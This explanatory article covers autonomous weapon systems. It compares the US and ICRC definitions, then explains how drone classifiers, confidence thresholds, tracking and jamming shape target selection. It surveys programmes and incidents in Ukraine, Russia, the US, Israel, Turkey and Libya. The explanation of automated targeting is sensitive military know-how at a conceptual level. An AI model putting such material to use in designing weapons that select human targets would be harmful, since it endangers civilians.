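# Autonomous weapons and AI target identification: can a drone tell a combatant from a civilian?

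## What is an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Landmines and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles have worked that way for decades. Newer systems include cheap camera drones whose software, trained on example images, can pick out a vehicle or a person and steer the attack. For more than ten years, states have debated what the term means and what rules should apply to such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

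### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a crew launches a small drone with an explosive charge towards a stretch of road where they expect enemy armour, and a pilot watches its video over a radio link. If jamming cuts the link before the drone reaches the road, what the drone does next depends on its software. It may abort by turning back or coming down somewhere empty. If the pilot had already marked a particular tank on the screen, the drone may fly on and hit that tank; engineers call this terminal guidance. Or it may search the road, compare what the camera picks up with a stored description of a target, and dive at whatever matches. The drone selects its own target only in this last case.

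*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, requires a system to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must break off if it cannot stay within those limits. A drone still within them may continue despite losing the link, provided its designers and commanders have met the directive's other conditions.

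The Department of Defense counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon system, and puts it through the same senior review as other autonomous weapons unless an exemption applies. A drone that a pilot usually steers, but that can pick its own target when jammed, is therefore an autonomous weapon even before any jamming occurs.

### Two definitions and four weapons

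The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". The key word is "select"; "engage" is the military term for attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that that year's revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, so a crew that sends a drone against any tank of a certain model on the road has left the selection to the software.

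The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, uses nearly the same verbs but also describes how the weapon works. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. The sensor can be as simple as a pressure plate, so an autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence.

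Four weapons show where the two definitions agree and differ. In the table, "loitering munition" means a drone that carries its own warhead, waits over an area and destroys itself in the attack.

| Weapon | What sets off the attack | US directive | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Weight or contact | Outside the directive, which exempts mines | Autonomous |
| Ship's missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Radar track of an incoming missile | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Autonomous |
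| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Emissions from a radar | Autonomous if the crew chose only a type of radar; semi-autonomous if they chose a particular one | Autonomous if any matching radar can trigger it |
| Camera-guided drone, pilot marks the target | The pilot's choice | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Camera-guided drone, software searches | A match with the target profile | Autonomous | Autonomous |

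The landmine is the only clear disagreement, and it is mostly about which rules apply to mines. Mines fit the directive's definition well enough, but its scope clause excludes them. The camera-guided drone needs two rows because its category changes when the crew switches modes, even though the airframe and camera stay the same.

Fire-and-forget missiles are harder to classify, because the hardware alone doesn't settle whether they are autonomous under either the Department of Defense's definition or the ICRC's. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on. The Department classes these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's view at that moment are the ones they picked. The same missile would arguably be autonomous if the crew were less sure which targets would be in view. The ICRC excludes weapons that merely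 lock on to pre-defined targets, but a seeker that homes in on whatever fits its profile closely resembles the mechanism in the ICRC's definition.

The CCW's expert group distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons in much the same way as the Pentagon. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair stated for the record in September 2026 that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they name only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still fits the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon.

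### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon selects and attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Everyone is *out of the loop* if the weapon attacks and nobody intervenes, or nobody could intervene in time.

These terms are less exact than they sound. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area as out of the loop, even though its commander can switch it off and so might seem to be on the loop. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor the same way. Its reason is that people cannot watch and react nearly as fast as these machines. On this view, the difference between "on" and "out" is one of degree. That seems right, because the less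 time someone has to use an off switch, the less control it gives them.

The same entry treats "on the loop" as another name for "semi-autonomous", which can mislead readers of US policy. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets under supervision is an operator-supervised *autonomous* weapon. The ICRC also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and reports that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time. The fact that a human can always intervene therefore doesn't show that a weapon is not autonomous.

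US policy does not require a "human in the loop". The CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank analysis that predates the policy's 2023 revision, noted that the phrase had never appeared in it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who had run the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, was still correcting officials and world leaders who cited the requirement. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by choosing the area, time and type of target without approving each attack.

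Autonomy belongs to particular functions, and some of the difficulty in defining autonomous weapons comes from applying the word to a whole machine. Software can take over a drone's flying, searching, target selection or attack while a person controls the rest. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use a finer military breakdown: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They consider it much less troubling for software to track a target that a person has already identified than for software to find the target and hand it to a person for tracking. A drone that takes off, avoids trees and lands by itself, but attacks only what its pilot has picked, is not an autonomous weapon under either the American or the ICRC definition. The ICRC definition does include a buried mine, which cannot navigate, so a machine's sophistication has little to do with whether it counts.

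### Software that recommends targets

Armed forces also use software that does not fire weapons. Such a program might analyze drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals and list suggested targets. An officer then decides which of them to attack, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. These programs are usually called decision-support systems, and the ICRC excludes them from its definition of autonomous weapons. The US directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. If the software is part of a weapon but only alerts an operator to possible targets, and the operator still chooses which to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous.

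The distinction depends on what the software's output is connected to. The same image-recognition program can draw a box on an officer's screen or feed a drone's flight controls, and only the second arrangement makes an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that would treat the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal has some merit, since a list of targets can shape an attack more than the missile does. But the wider definition could also include programs whose users actually check every entry, and it would then be a poor indication of whether a person or a machine had selected the target.

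### What a trained classifier is

Older autonomous weapons follow rules that people wrote. A ship's missile-defence gun, for example, might fire if radar shows an object closing on the ship faster than a set speed, on a path that will pass within a set distance. An engineer can read the rule and work out in advance which objects would satisfy it.

Nobody can write a rule for what a tank looks like from every angle, in snow, or half under a tree, so engineers train a classifier instead. They collect thousands of images, and people label each one "tank", "truck" or "tractor". The classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often millions of them, that takes in the pixels of an image and produces a score for each class. At the start, the scores are close to useless. During training, a computer compares the scores for each image with the correct label and shifts all the values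 slightly so that the right class would score higher next time. After many passes through the images, the function usually scores the right class highest and, if training has gone well, does the same on similar new images. Military engineers call software that finds objects in sensor data and classifies them in this way automatic target recognition.

Suppose the function gives a new image raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 0 for tractor. A common method raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives roughly 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and then divides each result by their sum, 63. The resulting scores are about 0.87 for tank, 0.12 for truck and 0.02 for tractor. The designers also set a confidence threshold, the score above which the software accepts its classification and acts on it. The drone would treat this object as a tank if the threshold were 0.8, but not if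 it were 0.9.

The 0.87 does not mean that the software is right 87 times in 100; only testing can establish how often it is right. The shares add up to one across the classes that the designers chose. If the image shows an ambulance, and the designers included no class for ambulances or for "none of these", the software will still divide the whole among tank, truck and tractor.

When a weapon uses a classifier, its target profile is whatever pattern the training produced, which a lawyer or commander can't read the way they could read a written rule. Engineers find out what triggers it mainly by testing it on more images. The ICRC holds that nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain. But a clear rule can still be a bad one, since a landmine that explodes when stepped on will also explode under a child's foot.

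These systems normally do not keep learning after deployment. Training needs correct labels, and nobody can tell a drone in flight whether the object it classified as a tank was one. Engineers fix the classifier's learned values before the mission, and if footage from the field shows mistakes, they retrain it and load a new version. The US Department of Defense assumes this cycle in its policy. It requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system on new data, and new tests of any change made after the initial operational trials.

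A weapon that rewrote itself in the field would break that arrangement, because the version in the air would no longer be the version the testers had approved. Lundgren and Wood conclude that such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces must carry out before using it. The ICRC argues that if a weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun, its user cannot foresee what it will strike, so the weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature.

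### Why states still disagree about the term

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Lundgren and Wood partly explain why in a paper dated 3 November 2026. They divide existing definitions into a "standard" view, which the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch share, and a "demanding" view, which reserves the term for much more capable machines.

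A government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly can renounce them without giving anything up. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and in the same document declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Hardly any machine at the time could have met that definition, whereas under the standard one, any navy with an automatic missile-defence gun already has autonomous weapons. The ministry has since softened its wording.

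A demanding definition can also help opponents of the weapons. Lundgren and Wood's main example is a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which describes an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this makes self-modification part of the concept. Since nobody could test a self-modifying weapon properly, a ban would follow from the definition before anyone had argued for it. This objection is fair to definitions that require learning in the field, but it fits this one less well than they suggest. Taddeo and Blanchard say only that a weapon *may* be able to change its own rules, and a drone already changes an internal state when it switches from searching to attacking.

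Lundgren and Wood argue that the standard view, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it covers combat dogs and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign readers and sends them propaganda. They also argue that it wrongly excludes a weapon that has temporarily broken down, because the weapon no longer "can" select anything. They propose a base definition of autonomous weapons as machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add what matters for their purpose, such as which functions are autonomous or whether the targets are people or objects. This would help scholars who misunderstand one another because they define the term differently. It would help diplomats less, because a treaty needs one fixed scope and each added term changes whose weapons it covers.

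The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the CCW's expert group at the UN, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, records that some delegations feared "identify" would narrow the scope. Presumably this was because a weapon would then have to perform three functions to count, instead of two. Delegations also disagreed over "lethal". One objection in 2025 was that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair kept the word and added a sentence saying that a weapon used only to destroy objects could still qualify, then later removed the text defining "lethal".

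In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the description or narrow its scope. On 31 August the chair was still circulating suggestions for that paragraph, which UNODA lists. A United Nations transcript confirms that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The agreed description, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They think this is still too broad because debris from a missile shot down over a town can kill, so a purely defensive interceptor would count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

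## How does a drone identify and attack a target without an operator?

Even when a drone attacks without an operator, people have made many of the choices earlier and in more general terms. They choose a kind of target, and the software finds individual objects that fit. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection as gradually narrowing a pool of candidates, and expects autonomous weapons to perform only the last part of this process for the foreseeable future.

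### From launch to impact

The drone sent to a road where its crew expects enemy tanks could instead carry software that searches by itself. Before launch, people set the area, the hours in which the drone may attack, the class of target, the target profile, the confidence threshold and a rule for choosing among several matches. They also judge whether members of the class are lawful targets at all, because the software only compares images with a profile. The limits set before launch are the strongest control anyone has over the attack, since they hold even if the radio fails. But they are based on what people knew at launch, so they don't account for a bus that breaks down beside the tanks an hour later.

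The drone then flies to the area and searches it. It has to track its position to stay within the area's limits. Where jamming blocks satellite navigation, some Ukrainian drones compare the roads and rivers in the camera image with stored satellite pictures, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike* (2026). The camera shows only what is in front of it and in the open. The drone also lacks most of what a headquarters knows, such as a report that the tanks left last night. A person with a working link to the drone can act on such a report by redirecting or recalling the drone.

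CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* divides automatic target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. In detection, the software draws a box around each patch of the image that probably contains an object. The later steps use only what the software has boxed, so if it boxes a truck but misses the man standing beside it, it does not classify or track the man.

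The classifier then scores the object in each box on its appearance, so an abandoned tank may score as high as one about to fire. CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, fog, darkness and dense city streets among the things that confuse the software. A person watching the video can reject a mistaken box, although a good decoy may fool them too.

Tracking links the box around an object in one video frame to the box around the same object in the next. The software predicts where the object should be from its earlier movement, then looks near that point for a box containing a similar-looking object. This can fail when two trucks pass each other or one goes behind a house. The drone may then follow the wrong truck while still using the first truck's classification. Sari points out that when time passes between detection and attack, only the tracking keeps the identification valid.

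Tracking also lets the software combine many frames of the same object. Suppose a tractor had a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken for a tank in each frame, and the frames were independent. Over 100 frames, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Designers can guard against this by requiring the match to persist across successive frames. That deals with errors caused by glare and blur, but not with a tractor that looks like a tank from the drone's angle, because successive frames show almost the same view and repeat the mistake.

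The "decision" to attack is then a short set of tests. The attack begins if the object is in a permitted class, its score is above the threshold, it is inside the area, and there is still time. In Sari's description of such a weapon, a match serves as both validation of the target and approval to strike it. The bus affects the outcome only if somebody wrote a test for nearby civilians and the software detected the bus. A supervisor can still veto the attack here if the video is arriving and enough seconds are left to look at it.

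The terminal phase covers the last several hundred metres, according to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026). The software steers the drone to keep the target in the right position in the image, correcting for wind and the target's movement. As the drone gets closer, its camera covers less ground, so a person walking in from the side may never appear in the image. According to CSIS, pilots of some Ukrainian systems can make small corrections to the aim if they still have a link to the drone.

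An attack can go wrong at this stage even if the software classifies everything correctly. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. This account comes from The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays Ukrainian findings published by the New York Times.

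The drone can abort up to some point in its dive. It would usually do so because it lost track of the target, the score fell below the threshold, it reached a time limit or a person ordered it to stop. Sari gives the example of a radar-seeking loitering munition that breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. That rule is simple because the signal that triggers the attack is also what makes the object a target. Breaking off for civilians is harder because the software has to detect them first. Sari concludes that programming weapons to disengage whenever they identify a risk of civilian harm would demand less of the technology but severely limit the weapons' usefulness.

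### What the confidence threshold changes

Suppose the software has drawn boxes around five objects near the road, and enough drones are overhead to attack every object it accepts as a tank. The scores below are invented.

| Object | Score for "tank" | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 0.96 | Attacked | Attacked |
| Excavator on tracks | 0.78 | Attacked by mistake | Left alone |
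| Tank under branches | 0.71 | Attacked | Missed |
| Tank half behind a wall | 0.52 | Missed | Missed |
| Tractor | 0.30 | Left alone | Left alone |

At a threshold of 0.6, the drones make three attacks. Two hit tanks and one hits the excavator, which is a false positive. At 0.9, they make one attack, on a tank. This spares the excavator and its driver, but two tanks escape, including the one under the branches. No threshold would let the drones hit that tank and spare the excavator, because the excavator scored higher. To get both right, the force would need a better classifier, a better view or a person who looks at the picture.

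This trade-off applies to any fixed set of scores. Any object that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.6, so raising the threshold can never add a false positive or recover a missed target. It also doesn't help with confident mistakes, because at either threshold the drone would attack an inflatable decoy that scored 0.95.

The number of false positives also depends on where the drone searches. If the software wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in 200, it will accept about five on a road that 1,000 civilian vehicles use and none on a road closed to civilians. Choosing the search area can therefore reduce false positives more than adjusting the threshold does.

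Sari argues that the level of certainty the law of war requires for an attack depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentifying the target. A threshold set before launch is poorly suited to this standard. A confidence threshold of 0.8 might be defensible on an empty road but reckless once a bus has arrived, and the software will apply it in both cases unless its designers have given it a way to detect the difference.

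### Who picks the individual target

Drones with similar software can leave very different choices to people. In the most limited arrangement, called terminal guidance, the software follows a target that a person has marked. CSIS saw a demonstration in which the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over, with one algorithm tracking the truck and another flying the drone. A person chose the target, though the software may still lose the truck or hit the wrong part of it.

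Alternatively, the software can propose targets for a person to approve. It searches the video, draws a box around anything that looks like a tank, and waits for the operator to decide. The operator sees mostly what the software has found, and so may never consider a tank that it missed. People also dispute whether approving the software's suggestions amounts to real control.

In an autonomous weapon, people specify a class of target, such as "tanks on this road before noon", and the software chooses which tank to attack, though it may choose something that only looks like one. The only technical change may be that the software no longer waits for a person. Sari gives the example of an Israeli guided bomb whose operator assigns it a particular target. The manufacturer says the user's policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target.

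For most of the war in Ukraine, software steered drones only after a pilot had picked the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the Zaporizhzhia findings, notes that neither side had used machine vision at scale in any other way. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still generally needed an operator to identify the target. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the filling station, where the software chose what to hit.

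### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A jammer transmits a strong signal on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use, which drowns out their signals. The pilot may lose the video, the controls or both. Terminal guidance avoids much of this problem because the pilot can mark the target before the drone reaches the jammed zone, and the drone can then continue the attack even if the link fails. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment out to a few hundred metres, while Ukrainian software can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said that his unit could not have hit it without such guidance.

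According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to favour the technology. Resistance to jamming explains only part of the improvement. The software also requires less piloting skill and avoids the delay on the radio link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 to 42 metres in that time, so a pilot may be steering at a place the truck has already left.

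If jamming covers the whole area where the pilot would have to look for a target, the pilot can't see a tank to mark it. Software that proposes targets and waits for approval fails too, because the drone has to send a picture and receive an answer while the tank is still in view. A drone that selects a target from a class by itself needs no link after launch. Perrin de Brichambaut (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, describes the reasoning in Ukraine that if jamming breaks the link to the operator, drones should be built not to depend on one. According to Meduza, investigators found that the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for communicating with an operator. They therefore had no control link to jam, and no supervisor could have called off the attack.

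Armies can respond to jamming without making drones fully autonomous. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* calls these the best way to avoid jamming entirely, but suggests that terminal guidance may be cheaper. A commander can also accept that a drone will come home or crash if it loses its link before anyone has marked a target. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a June 2026 report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, Valle (2026) noted that pilots still flew the drones by hand most of the way, and judged that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Each alternative to autonomy means higher costs, shorter range or missed targets.

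### Tanks, people and combatants

A particular type of tank is fairly easy for a drone to recognise because every example has much the same shape and size, and few civilian objects closely resemble it. Its appearance also largely establishes its status, because a tank is a military object whoever is nearby. The ICRC notes that armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there were no civilians.

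A person is harder to recognise from the air than a tank. Seen from above, a tank covers roughly 25 square metres and a standing person perhaps a quarter of a square metre, so at the same distance the person takes up about a hundredth as many pixels. People also crouch, lie down, carry things and disappear into groups. Still, anyone labelling a clear training image can see whether it contains a person, and better cameras and more images should improve recognition.

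Whether someone is a combatant depends on facts that may not be in the image. A fighter may wear jeans, and a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals. Suppose that seven in ten people with a certain appearance in a certain place are combatants. Software that can use only that appearance is most accurate when it labels them all combatants, but it will still be wrong about three in ten. Training it on more images of the same kind will not fix this, because those images also lack the information needed to tell combatants from civilians.

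In practice, developers use appearance as a stand-in for legal status. CSIS describes a Ukrainian program that sorts what it detects into classes including infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. The program learned from open-source data, so it identifies people as infantry when they resemble the examples with that label in its training images. Sari calls such stand-ins proxy features and notes that the weapon's reliability depends on how closely they correlate with legal status. The shape of a tank correlates closely, but clothing, posture and a long object in someone's hands are much less reliable, and a soldier trying to surrender may still have all three.

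## Which armed forces have such drones, and what have the drones done in combat?

Many armed forces fly drones whose software can follow a target that a pilot has marked. Several manufacturers sell drones that they say can also find and choose targets, but there is much less evidence that such a drone has chosen its own target in combat. Lists of purchases don't establish which armed forces have drones that can do this, because armies use the word "autonomous" for almost any machine that can move around without a pilot.

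### The United States: from Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) traces the idea to Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against a larger army. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted the drones to offset China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces". Officials called them "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. An enemy might have to shoot one down with a missile that cost far more.

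Officials also called the drones "autonomous", but this did not mean that they would all pick targets, or even carry weapons. Hicks suggested that Replicator might include sensor pods, ground vehicles that carry supplies, and communications systems in space. The Pentagon did name one loitering munition, the Switchblade 600, among its choices. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any such weapons.

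A former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the programme's first phase, was more positive. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), he said that the team had delivered hundreds, with thousands more in the pipeline, and that the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier. The two accounts are compatible if most of the drones were still on order. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified, so outsiders can't check it.

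A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by the magazine Responsible Statecraft, found that some of the systems were unreliable, some cost too much or took too long to build in quantity, and some were unfinished or only a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. Without such software, each additional drone needs roughly one more pilot.

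In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new organisation under US Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group's 2026 budget was $225.9 million. For 2027 the White House asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article, notes that only about $1 billion of this is in the ordinary defence budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Congress may refuse the request, and if it agrees, the group would have up to five years to commit the money. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts the Pentagon's total request for drones and defences against them at about $74 billion.

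Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would have to decide how many of its expensive traditional weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

The new group emphasizes software more than Replicator did. It wants programs that engineers can load on to any cheap airframe. The first example is Hivemind, a piloting program from the company Shield AI that is going into an American attack drone called LUCAS. Defense One calls Hivemind "AI pilot software", which doesn't make clear whether the program will choose LUCAS's targets or only fly the drone to them.

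On 29 June 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, placed the group under a single manager for nearly all unmanned systems. His memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), uses the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense. It gives the manager power over drone budgets, operational tests and the decision that a drone is ready for mass production. The manager can also stop the fielding of any system. This should speed up decisions, since one office can now settle questions that used to go through several. But the manager, whose job is to get drones to the troops quickly, also oversees the tests that might delay them.

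The plans for a headquarters grew during the year. In April Hegseth promised Congress a "sub-unified" command, one beneath an existing headquarters. In June a Senate committee proposed a full command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Hegseth announced the larger version, the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money, purchasing and careers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it.

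The command does not exist yet. A one-page planning memo of 30 November sets deadlines for creating it, which Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team had until 4 December to send out instructions and direct the services on careers in robotics. It must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach an initial working capability by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but if none arrives, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The start-up money depends on a reconciliation bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

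In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), a former Pentagon official said to expect "a fiasco financially". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, said the command was meant to deploy untested weapons and so cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. Hegseth had suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Engineers learn things from combat that they can't learn on a test range, and Ukraine's drone makers depend on this. But combat is a poor place to find out for the first time that a classifier mistakes tractors for tanks, and Pentagon policy requires realistic testing before an autonomous weapon is fielded.

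Defense One also objects that keeping a human in the loop becomes "a mathematical impossibility" when thousands of drones operate at once, which is too strong. If 1,000 drones each found a target within the same five minutes, and each check took 30 seconds, one person could check 10 targets in that time, so 100 people could check them all. An army could find 100 people, but it would also need 1,000 working video links, and saving on pilots and links is much of the reason for buying such drones. The Pentagon's policy does not require a person to approve each attack anyway. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, made the more modest point that the policy "really has to scale" with the Pentagon's budget, as Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reported. Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel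 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* compares.

### What other countries' drones reportedly do

Ukraine has the most combat experience with software-guided drones. Most of these drones use terminal guidance, but some makers claim theirs can do more. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. Saker had a commercial interest in making the claim, and nobody outside the company confirmed it.

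Much of the information about Russia's drones comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian investigators later reached a similar conclusion about the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. Because the Ukrainians have the wreckage, they are better placed than anyone else outside Russia to say what is inside these drones, but they also have reasons to stress how dangerous the drones are.

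Israel's clearest example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive at any air-defence radar it detects. The company's website calls it an autonomous weapon, according to a press article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war. Because the Harpy detects radar signals and needs no image classifier, it can't mistake a farmer for a soldier, but it could more plausibly mistake a civilian radar with similar emissions for a military one.

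Turkey's Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge. Its maker, STM, says onboard machine-learning software lets it respond to stationary or moving targets, such as vehicles and people. A pilot can also fly it by hand. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports the company's claim that 20 of the drones can work together as a swarm. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an essay by the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, interprets the drone as designed for use against people, which is its most important difference from the Harpy here. These claims about what the drone can do don't show how often its users have switched on the autonomous mode or how well it works.

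In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. He was repeating the companies' advertisements while arguing for American investment in AI. It is harder to establish what China's own forces use. The Pentagon based its case for Replicator on China's numbers of ships, missiles and troops, not on China having drones that choose targets.

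The German company Helsing unveiled an attack drone, the HX-2, in December 2024. Helsing said that the drone could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human would stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. These claims are consistent if the operator approves a target before the link fails and the drone then finds that target again. If the drone finds a new target after losing the link, nobody can approve or stop the attack. Makers have reasons to make both claims, because their customers want drones that survive jamming and their critics want humans in control.

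### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous drone attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government, using Turkish weapons, drove the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, back from Tripoli. A panel of experts described the offensive in a report to the UN Security Council a year later. After journalists noticed its passage on drones in May 2021, news outlets around the world reported that a robot might have killed someone autonomously.

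The experts write that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. They group these weapons together and do not attribute any particular attack to the Kargu-2. Unmanned combat aircraft, which pilots fly from the ground, could have carried out some or most of the attacks.

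The headlines rest mainly on the next sentence, in which the experts wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. A drone that does not *require* a link may still have one, and its pilot may use it. The sentence also fits terminal guidance, which needs no link once a pilot has marked the target. The experts did call it "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", and "find" suggests that the drone looks for the target itself, but they were describing how the weapons were programmed and what they could do, not an attack that took place.

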